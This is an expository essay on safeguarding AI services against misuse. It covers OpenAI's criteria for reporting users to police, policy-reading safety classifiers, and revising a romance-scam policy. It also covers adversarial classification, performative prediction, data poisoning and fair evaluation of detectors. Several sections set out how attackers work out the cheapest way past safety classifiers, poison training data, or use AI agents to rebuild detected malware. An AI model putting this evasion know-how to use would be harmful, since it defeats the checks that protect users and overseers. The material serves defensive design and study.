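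The shooting can't have prompted the first version of these criteria, because O'Leary, writing 16 days after the attack, dated the work with experts to "several months ago". After the shooting, OpenAI promised to develop the criteria further in light of it, give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess its automated detectors' thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, restates the flexible criteria without giving a more exact test.

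### Whether to act on one event

The main argument for acting on a single event is that waiting for a second could lead to deaths. One case can also refute an assumption. If a reporting rule is based on the expectation that people who are about to attack will describe the target, means and timing, a single attacker who didn't proves that the rule can miss one, though it would take more cases to show how often it does.

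Reports can also lead to an arrest before anyone is hurt. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Because he had named the victim, the weapon, the deadline and the car park where he would wait, the old criteria would probably have covered him. The case therefore supports reporting in general more than it supports wider criteria.

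The argument against widening a reporting rule after one attack is that the provider knows about the attacker it missed but not about the people the wider rule would report by mistake. Suppose a provider bans 2,000 accounts a year for violent content and reports 40 of them. Wider criteria would add 360 reports, including one of a person who goes on to attack. The extra reports do more good than harm only if preventing that attack outweighs 359 mistaken reports. Preventing a mass shooting may well outweigh them, if the police can act on the report, but preventing a broken window does not.

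Mistakenly reporting a user to the police can do much more damage than refusing to answer. OpenAI cited the arrest of a Brazilian farmer as an example of its reports doing good. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man, accused of discussing plans to kill his son, spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Reporting also reduces users' privacy. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes the public reaction when users learned of the practice, and some people with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with anything that could dissuade them.

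Wider criteria also require more reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the messages it had to read. If the extra cases delay the review of urgent ones, wider criteria could lead to fewer timely reports.

A grave event therefore justifies reopening the rule at once and, where mistakes are reversible, taking a temporary measure such as reviewing similar accounts more closely. Before making wider reporting permanent, staff should apply the proposed criteria to past bans and count how many more people they would have reported. OpenAI's change passes part of this test because it removes a condition that a real attacker can easily fail to meet. But the company, which says it made more than 200 reports between July and September 2026, gives no earlier figure for comparison and no count of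 mistaken reports. The safety reports it has promised every six months from early 2027 could supply both.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and another training run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the policy as input along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a change to the policy's wording takes effect with the next request.

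OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When launching a new model, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as staff learn how people use the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the public models with Safety Reasoner and three general-purpose models. In the first test, a model had to apply several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The other two tests use F1, which combines precision and recall, to score the models on a set of moderation examples from 2022 and on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot queries.

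| Model | Several policies at once | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger model without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

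A model can score low in the first column even if it is accurate on each policy. If the test used ten policies and a model were right 93 percent of the time on each, with independent errors, it would get all ten right only 48 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used. The training did help, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the version without it.

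None of the six is a conventional classifier, so the table doesn't test OpenAI's observation that conventional classifiers can still do better with enough labelled examples. A provider with one new case has too few examples for that, so the policy-reading model may be the only practical choice for the first weeks.

The larger public model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page says it fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Running such a model on everything still takes a lot of computing power. For some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of the computing power involved. To limit this burden, OpenAI screens in two stages and sometimes lets the check finish after the user has received the answer.

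The written reasoning helps staff find the policy phrase that led to a bad verdict, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including policies nobody supplied. Staff should therefore confirm a suspected fault by editing the phrase and rerunning the same items. They should test the edit on stored examples first, because even a careless edit takes effect with the next request.

### Rules, standards and precedents

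Legal scholars distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave its application to judgement. For example, "Never write a reusable message that asks for money" is a rule, and "Do not help anyone deceive another person for gain" is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that arise often.

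Content moderators apply their policies millions of times and have mostly preferred detailed rules, which thousands of reviewers can follow consistently. But such rules can also give absurd results. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it broke its nudity rules, then restored it after protests. The rule about reusable messages would similarly stop a charity from drafting a fundraising letter, and a scammer could get around it by asking for each message separately.

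OpenAI's reporting criteria moved from something close to a rule, a checklist of target, means and timing, toward a standard that relies more on judgment. Staff can now act on a threat that doesn't fit the checklist, but two reviewers are more likely to disagree, and a user can't predict what will lead to a report. Models that read the policy make a standard easier to apply, but their verdicts aren't necessarily consistent.

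As a compromise, the provider can keep a standard and attach precedents, which are decided cases that show how it applies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, treats its earlier decisions as persuasive when the facts are similar. *Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) proposes a version of this for AI. It starts with real questions that people might ask an AI system. Experts identify the features that matter, such as who is asking and what is at stake. A language model then varies those features to create new cases, and members of the public judge the results.

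A repository built from confirmed misuse would start with almost only abusive cases, so a reviewer looking for the closest precedent would nearly always find a violation. To correct this, staff have to deliberately add cases that were judged legitimate, including successful appeals. They also have to record the reason for each decision, because otherwise a reviewer may match a new case on the wrong feature.

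### A revision for the romance scam

The public ban on scams already covers the fictional group and can stay as it is. The internal guideline for reviewers forbids "content for romance scams", but reviewers disagree about whether this includes a false dating profile written weeks before anyone asks for money. When two of them read the 110 persona transcripts with the account histories, one marks 48 as violations and the other marks 12. Reviewers disagree in the same way about transcripts from the four older campaigns.

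The revised guideline reads: "A user breaks the fraud rule by seeking help to win or keep a real person's trust under a false identity, where the conversation or account history shows an intention to obtain money or something else of value. The user need not have asked for money yet. A false detail, affection or a request for money is not enough by itself." These precedents accompany the guideline.

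| Borderline case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A profile for a widowed engineer, with notes on which of six matches own their homes | Violation | The notes show what the false identity is for |
| A profile in which the user claims to be five years younger | Allowed | A lie, but no sign of an attempt to obtain anything of value |
| An affectionate reply from an account that told another target a contradictory life story and asked her for a loan | Violation | The account history supplies the intention |
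| A message asking a partner abroad for half the rent, with no sign of a false identity | Allowed | Couples discuss money |
| A false persona to keep a known scammer talking and waste his time | Allowed | The user deceives a real person but seeks nothing of value |
| A paid dating service whose personas deny being automated | Violation of the rule on bots that claim to be human | Staff can act without proving an intention to defraud |

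With the new wording, the same reviewers disagree on 6 of the 110 transcripts. Because they have already discussed these transcripts, the provider repeats the exercise with two other reviewers. It also searches ordinary traffic for users whom only the new wording would catch. It finds people who hide their real names on dating sites because a former partner is stalking them, and adds one such case to the table as allowed.

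### Relabelling old cases

A label records how someone applied the rule in force at the time, so a new rule can make old labels wrong. Suppose a new rule changes 40 of the 400 items in a test set from allowed to violation. A classifier that applied the new rule perfectly would score 90 percent against the old labels, while one that applied the old rule perfectly would score 100 percent. Staff who forgot to relabel the test set would choose the classifier that applies the old rule. In training data, the outdated labels would teach the classifier to allow the kinds of requests that new examples label as violations.

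The work is manageable if every label includes the policy version used, and if the file records the user's request separately from the verdict. Staff can then search for the cases that the new wording affects. A model given both versions of the policy can judge each case under each version and flag those where its verdict changes. People should check all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, because the model may misread both versions in the same way.

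A transcript whose policy label changes doesn't always need a new training label. Many of the persona transcripts become violations under the revised guideline because of something elsewhere in the account's history, so they should be kept out of the training data for a classifier that reads single exchanges.

Staff also have to reconsider past decisions when a rule changes. A user whose conduct was allowed at the time shouldn't lose an account under a later rule, but someone banned under a rule that the provider has since narrowed may deserve the account back. When the provider widens its criteria for reporting users to police, staff have to check earlier bans against the new criteria. If OpenAI's flexible criteria were already wide enough in late 2025 to cover the Tumbler Ridge account, applying them to earlier bans could have brought it to police attention before the attack. O'Leary's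 letter doesn't mention such a review.

### How much to publish

Anthropic published its 2026 policy 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. Attackers see this notice too, but a provider can keep enforcing its old rules until the new ones take effect. This is another advantage of revisions that mostly clarify existing rules.

A policy detail is generally worth publishing if an honest user would act differently after reading it. Prohibitions, exemptions, penalties and appeal procedures meet this test, but the signals that detectors look for generally don't. In the romance-scam case, the provider can announce that a scam counts as fraud from the first message, but it should not disclose that it compares life stories across accounts. Exemptions have to be public to be useful, and Anthropic's policy states publicly that security professionals and life scientists can apply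 for adjusted safeguards.

OpenAI divides its material in a similar way. In March 2026 it released policies on teenage safety, written as prompts that developers can give to a model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. For police reports, OpenAI publishes the general standard but not the structured criteria that its investigators use to assess risk. A would-be attacker could learn from those criteria what to leave out. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are fair, so a provider should let independent experts read them in full and should publish how many reports it makes and how many prove mistaken.

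## Anticipating how attackers respond

Even if a provider keeps its detection signals secret, attackers can see which requests succeed and how long their accounts last, and they adjust their behaviour. Some changes in abuse are unrelated to safeguards, such as the romance scammers probably writing about Christmas in December. But if they drop the header with the target's age, job and mood a week after a filter starts blocking it, the filter is the likely reason.

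Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes both kinds of change in email. In a 2002 spam archive, words such as "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in a single week as a money-transfer scam spread, and "Christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men were sent in large numbers and soon disappeared. Other changes were responses to better filtering. When email programs began to block words such as "viagra", spammers broke them up with punctuation or hidden code, which kept them readable to people but hid them from simple filters. Some filters then removed these insertions and counted them as evidence of spam. Spammers also added ordinary words to make their messages look innocent.

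Retraining on recent data is often enough for ordinary drift. But when the safeguard itself causes the drift, a retrained version is likely to cause more, so the provider has to consider how attackers will respond before releasing it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect this kind of drift.

### The cheapest way past a filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and pays a cost for each change to it. If change i costs wᵢ and lowers the message's spam score by sᵢ, and the score is g above the threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes that

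minimises the sum of wᵢ, provided that the sum of sᵢ is at least g.

A spammer alters a message to evade a filter only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. For example, a spammer gains nothing by disguising an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

This invented example applies this to the romance scam. Two filters each add up points for signs of a scam and flag any account with 5 or more. The scammers' usual accounts score 10 on both, and getting an account past either filter is worth 10 to them.

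| Sign of a scam | Cost of removing it | Points in filter A | Points in filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header with the target's details | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pet names | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Replies pasted from many targets | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Requests for money | 20 | 1 | 4 |

The scammers can get past filter A by dropping the header and the pet names, which costs 3 and lowers their score to 3. The same changes leave their score on filter B at 8. Their cheapest way past filter B is to stop pasting replies as well, which brings the total cost to 15, more than an account is worth. Filter A might do better in a test on old transcripts, because most of them contain the header. If it did, a provider that relied on that test alone would choose the filter that is easier to evade. But a sign that is costly to remove helps only if honest users rarely show it. Many honest users ask for money, so filter B relies on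 a combination of signs.

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into the message it receives, and adds up their probabilities:

probability of seeing message x′ from a spammer = sum of the probabilities of all original messages x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message that falls just below the threshold and contains typical camouflage is therefore rated as more suspicious than it would be by an ordinary filter.

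The researchers tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. When the spammers replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164. The new filter also made slightly fewer false alarms, because it was designed on the assumption that little spam would arrive undisguised.

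These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, but show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple classifier to evade it.

When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game in which spammers add words, it never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammers switched to others, and once the old words had disappeared from spam, the filter counted them as evidence of legitimate mail again. This happened because each retraining used only the latest round of messages. A provider that trains only on its newest cases risks the same cycle, so it should keep old campaigns in the training data even after attackers have abandoned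 those methods.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant reads it and may spend resources to change before being classified. Jury wants the result to match what Contestant was like before any change.

In one of their examples, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well. If it uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose parents will buy up to 40 books to get a child admitted, and the school wants children from homes that started with at least 50. It can require 90 books, which only families that started with at least 50 will find worth reaching. But a family with 60 books now has to buy 30 more for a place its child already deserved.

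Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one. For general cost functions, even finding an approximate solution can be computationally intractable.

AI providers have to decide how strictly to verify security professionals or biologists who apply for adjusted safeguards. If an attacker will spend $500 on a false identity, fooling the check has to cost more than that. But stricter checks also burden honest applicants, especially students and independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them.

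Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated roughly how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature. They assigned a large loss to removing a link or a phone number, because the advertisement needs one, and a loss one-tenth as large to changing the number of words. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimated losses were partly wrong. This is encouraging for providers, who can only guess at what attackers lose by adapting.

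### Why retraining may never settle

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses any model whose use changes the data it later receives. Its theory covers strategic classification but requires only a limit on how far the data shift when the model changes, not a list of attackers' costs.

Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that result from using it. A model θ* is performatively stable if

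θ* = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on the data that its own use produced gives the same model back.

Suppose the best weight for the scammers' header would be 10 if they ignored the filter. Each point of weight in the current version makes enough of them stop using the header to lower the best weight for the next version by half a point. Starting from 10, retraining gives weights of 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, which settle at about 6.7. If each point instead lowers the next weight by a full point, retraining alternates between 10 and 0 forever, because scammers abandon the header when the filter blocks it and bring it back when the next version ignores it.

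Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its slope changes. In the header example, γ and β are equal if the loss is the squared error, so ε has to be below 1. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to converge. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that a cleverer procedure is unlikely to help in general. Just beyond the limit, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known.

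Even a stable model may perform badly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that retraining can settle on a model far from the best available one. For example, a filter could be stable because the remaining scammers all write messages that it can't distinguish from honest ones. Retraining would then change nothing, and the fraud would continue.

No provider can measure ε for its attackers, who may also change their methods more abruptly than the theory allows. Still, relying less on features that attackers can easily change should reduce ε. Smaller updates can also reduce the swings, but they leave known abuse uncaught for longer.

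### Attackers' responses in practice

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a defence system that checked 25 billion actions a day. Facebook's engineers aimed to make their responses to attacks take effect sooner, and to make attackers take longer to notice those responses and work around them.

In one case, attackers used hijacked accounts to send people links to fake login pages. Facebook filtered the messages by their predictable subject lines, so the attackers disguised them with punctuation, code and images. Facebook then treated user reports, the senders' network addresses and the disguises themselves as signs of abuse. To get around the address checks, the attackers had to route their traffic through proxies and infected computers around the world, which was harder than rewording a message.

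Stein and colleagues often preferred speed to accuracy. They would rather respond to an attack today, when it affects 1,000 users, with a 2 percent false positive rate than respond tomorrow, when it affects 100,000, with a 1 percent rate. This makes sense for attacks that spread from one hijacked account to the next. Most misuse of an AI assistant doesn't spread that way, so a provider can often take another day to reduce false positives unless the possible harm is severe.

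By 2026, attackers could automate much of the work of adapting to detection. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Once a rebuilt version went undetected, the agents put it on disposable servers for live operations. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group also designed some malware to block security updates on victims' computers, so that new detection signatures would not reach them.

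GTG-20006 was evading security products, not an AI provider's classifiers. Attackers can often test malware privately against a copy of a security product. To test a provider's classifier, they usually have to send requests to the provider, which can record the requests, link related ones and limit how many are sent. A provider loses part of this advantage if it publishes the classifier or explains every block in detail.

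The case shows how weak fixed signatures have become. A signature matches a specific feature of known malware, and it used to delay attackers for as long as people needed to rebuild their tools. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write and deploy them. Signatures still work against attackers who don't adapt, but a provider shouldn't rely on them alone. As the pyramid of pain suggests, the group could replace its files more easily than its methods, such as stealing saved passwords and exporting whole mailboxes.

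### Slowing attackers down

A provider can delay bans or close many accounts at once to make it harder for attackers to work out what gave them away. Attackers who lose an account minutes after a particular request can guess the cause, but they learn much less if they lose 12 accounts on the same day several weeks later. Waiting also gives investigators time to find the rest of a network.

The abuse continues while investigators look for the rest of a group's accounts. Suppose they have found 3 of the romance scammers' 12 accounts, and the group takes $2,000 a day from its victims. If finding the other nine takes ten days, victims would lose $20,000 in that time. The delay is worthwhile only if banning all 12 together prevents larger losses later, and the people who lose money in the meantime have no say in the decision. One reason to act early, given by Stein and colleagues, is that fake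 accounts are worth less to attackers if they don't last long enough to become productive.

A provider shouldn't wait when someone is in danger or an intrusion is under way. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. For lesser harms, the provider can refuse harmful requests immediately and delay only the ban, although refusals give attackers some information. If a provider closes accounts in batches and the evidence linking them is wrong, many innocent users lose access on the same day and need their appeals heard at once.

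Giving banned users little explanation also slows attackers down. Facebook went further and let suspected phishers see their own messages while hiding those messages from everyone else. An AI provider could similarly give suspected abusers worse answers without telling them, but wrongly suspected users might rely on those answers. Anthropic has had to reverse its hidden limits on Fable 5 and apologise for them. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy is unreliable, because details leak out and outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions.

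Wrongly banned users can't answer an accusation nobody has explained to them. A ban notice can name the rule, the type of conduct and the approximate dates without revealing which signal started the investigation. If the notice says that the account wrote messages in May asking people for money under false names, a novelist can explain that the messages were for a manuscript. Whoever decides the appeal should see the whole file.

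Attackers must change more than one thing at once to evade several independent signals. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of evading each of three signals, and each signal has a false positive rate of 0.05 percent.

| When the provider acts | Attacker's chance of escaping | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One particular signal fires | 30% | 0.05% |
| Any of the three fires | 2.7% | 0.15% |
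| At least two of the three fire | 21.6% | Less than 0.0001% |

The figures hold only if the signals are fully independent, and real signals rarely are. Adding signals such as payment details or links between accounts also requires collecting and comparing more information about all users.

Bans are more effective when new accounts are expensive. Suppose a scam account costs $5 to open, earns $40 a day and lasts five days, for a profit of $195. Raising the opening cost to $50 still leaves a profit of $150, and banning the account after one day instead still leaves $35. With both changes, the scammer loses $10.

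Providers can make misuse harder by requiring a verified phone number, payment card or identity document, or by limiting what new accounts can do. These requirements keep out some honest people, including those who have no bank card or have good reason to hide their identity. They also make stolen access more attractive. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker but can interrupt its owner's work.

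Sharing findings with other providers makes it harder for a banned attacker to continue elsewhere. Anthropic shared intelligence from its September 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners where it considered this appropriate. But sharing also spreads mistakes. A person wrongly banned by one company could lose access to several, and the others may not learn of a successful appeal. Providers should therefore share attackers' methods and technical indicators more readily than names, state how confident they are, and send corrections when they overturn a ban. A company that receives a report should investigate rather than ban someone on the report alone. Wider sharing also increases the risk that attackers will learn what the provider knows.

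### Attackers who move elsewhere

Attackers who can't use one provider's model may switch to another. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It pointed to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models. Underground markets were also selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

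These reports show that attackers have alternatives, but not how many turned to them because of safeguards. Some may simply prefer a cheaper model.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI provider, and no provider can refuse their requests or close their account. Resellers often pass requests on to a provider's model, so the provider's classifiers can still check them, but the provider will find it harder to tell customers apart when they share the reseller's account.

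A fall in confirmed cases doesn't prove that abuse has fallen. Reports from police, victims and security companies can help show whether it has moved elsewhere. Safeguards can still help if they leave attackers with a weaker model or higher costs. The British agency said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. For attacks like these, one provider's refusal may prevent little harm.

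### When abusers write the training data

Confirmed cases contain text written by abusers, some of whom may try to influence the classifier that a provider trains on it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small share of planted cases can distort a classifier. Providers therefore need to check training data even when it comes from a genuine investigation.

A person should confirm each case before its text enters the training data, using evidence beyond the text, such as payments, victims' reports or links to other accounts. Staff can also catch planted text during the routine review of generated variants. Confirmation slows updates, but a temporary filter can provide protection until they are ready.

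Limiting the share of training examples from any one source reduces the influence of a single abuser. Capping each campaign at a quarter of the examples may help against overfitting, but that cap is far too loose to prevent deliberate corruption of the training data. The provider could set a much lower cap for cases involving new accounts or anonymous tips, and a higher one for campaigns that outside evidence confirms. Linked accounts should share a cap, or an abuser could get around it by opening more accounts. However, if only one group has used a new method, a strict cap also limits how much the classifier can learn about that method.

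Attackers can manipulate user reports too. Facebook responded by tracking the reputation of the people who sent reports and limiting how many they could send.

In 2008 Nelson and colleagues proposed a test for spam filters called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a filter with and without a candidate message, then compares the two versions on other messages whose labels are known. If adding the candidate clearly makes the filter worse, the test rejects the message. In their experiments, the test caught every message from an attack meant to disrupt the filter broadly and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against an attack aimed at one future message, because the comparison messages did not reveal the damage.

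Retraining a large classifier for every example would take too long, so an AI provider can apply the test to whole cases. Suppose the current classifier makes 60 errors on 5,000 trusted examples. Adding the variants from one new case reduces this to 57, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding those from another raises it to 110, mostly because the classifier starts flagging legitimate translations, so the provider should hold back that case and examine it. The trusted examples should come from sources that abusers can't easily influence, and they should cover many subjects and professions, because the test can't detect damage in areas they leave out.

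A case can produce a bad result even if nobody planted it. The labels may be wrong, or the case may involve a new kind of abuse that the old test examples don't represent. If the provider automatically discarded every case that failed, it could lose some of the examples that would most improve its classifier.

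## Testing an update before release

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random fifth of the labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the errors on that fifth. With misuse cases, this overstates how well the classifier will work on new campaigns, because transcripts from the same campaign end up in both the training and test sets. If a provider divided the 400 romance-scam transcripts this way, about 62 of the 80 test transcripts would contain the group's header. A filter that looked only for that header would catch 78 percent of the test set but might catch none of the next group's transcripts.

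Generated variants add to the problem. The training set for that case has three drafts of each combination of pretext, language, task and format. After a random split, there is a 96 percent chance that a draft in the test set has at least one of the other two drafts of the same combination in the training data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared two ways of testing probe classifiers on 18 public datasets containing 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts: splitting the data randomly and holding out one whole dataset at a time. Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

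Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most influential features were such shortcuts, and standard corrections such as reweighting the examples didn't solve the problem. A provider has the same problem if its abusive examples all come from case files and its harmless ones all come from ordinary traffic.

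### Splits that keep related examples together

| Split by | What goes into the test set | What a good result supports | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases that began after a cut-off date | The safeguard would have caught the abuse that came next | A recent cut-off leaves few cases to test on |
| Campaign | Every transcript from the held-out campaigns | Detection doesn't depend on one campaign's wording | One actor may run several campaigns |
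| Actor | Every campaign by the held-out actors | Detection doesn't depend on one actor's habits | Attribution may be wrong or missing |
| Method | Every case that used one method, such as fake investments | The safeguard responds to the harm even when the steps are new | The training data lose a whole method |
| Language | Every case in one language | Protection carries over to languages without examples | Checking the labels takes fluent readers |

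A time-split test uses two dates for each case, the day the abuse began and the day staff confirmed it. The training data should contain only cases that staff had confirmed by the cut-off, because the others had no labels yet. The test set should contain only cases that began after the cut-off. If the cut-off is in June, a campaign that began in May and that staff confirmed in July should go in neither set.

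When the data is split into training and test sets, generated variants have to go in the same set as the case they came from, and each harmful example in the same set as its benign neighbour. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) applies this rule to 40,000 examples for detecting attacks on AI agents, giving each pair of near-identical attacks a shared number and keeping examples with the same number together. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that also removes duplicates across datasets and checks whether one threshold works on datasets the classifier hasn't seen.

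For jailbreaks, staff can hold out either a technique or a harm from the training data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) makes this distinction by treating safety on plain requests and robustness under attack as separate properties. If a classifier misses plain requests about a held-out harm, it probably hasn't learned to recognize that harm. If it catches the plain requests but misses the same requests in code, it hasn't learned to recognize the technique, and more examples of the harm won't help much.

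Each split requires a separately trained version of the classifier, so these tests measure how well the training method generalises. Staff can train the release version on nearly all the cases, but should hold back a few of the latest to test it.

### Time-aware testing in malware detection

Malware comes in families of closely related variants, and a classifier trained on one variant will often recognise the others. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* how far this had inflated published results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware, and proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Malware and legitimate apps must come from the same period, or the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware.

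They then retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. The table gives their F1 scores with 10 percent malware throughout.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

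The third rule matters as much as the first. With 90 percent malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even on the correct time split, but a classifier that flagged every app would score 0.95. No provider can build a test set in which one exchange in 100,000 is abusive and still have enough abuse to measure. A provider can instead measure recall on confirmed cases and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, then combine them with the base rate to estimate precision.

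To compare classifiers that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive months,

AUT = the sum of (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2 for k from 1 to N − 1, divided by N − 1.

A classifier that scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 over four months has an AUT of 0.67, and one that stays at 0.70 has an AUT of 0.70. The first is still the better choice for a provider that retrains every month. The researchers found a real example in which a deep-learning classifier had the best AUT over two years, at 0.64, but DREBIN beat it for the first few months. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

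The realistic figures may still overstate performance, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out the apps that only a few antivirus programs had flagged, about 13 percent of their source collection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against removing doubtful items from test data, because the deployed system will encounter them. When testing on misuse cases, staff can report results for clear and unresolved ones separately.

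### Errors that a good split doesn't prevent

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, which was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers. Data snooping, in which a model benefits from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73 percent. It can happen before training starts, such as when staff use the whole dataset to choose features or remove outliers. The remedy is to separate the test data as soon as they arrive, so a provider should do this before anyone writes the description from which a model generates variants.

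In one experiment, Arp and colleagues trained the malware detector DREBIN on legitimate apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores. Its recall was 96 percent. When the malware also came from Google's store, recall fell to 85 percent, while accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. One of the five strongest signs of a legitimate app was the web address of Google's store. Staff can check whether a misuse classifier relies on similar clues by listing its most influential features and comparing it with a very simple model, such as a word count. If the simple model does nearly as well, the test is probably too easy.

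Choosing the threshold on the test data is another of the ten mistakes. Choosing it on harmless prompts that don't resemble those of real users can do as much damage. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, with thresholds meant to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts. When they set the threshold on 200 prompts from a curated collection, one detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was monitoring. With a sample of 200, chance could push the rate to about 9 percent, but not to 11.6 percent or higher.

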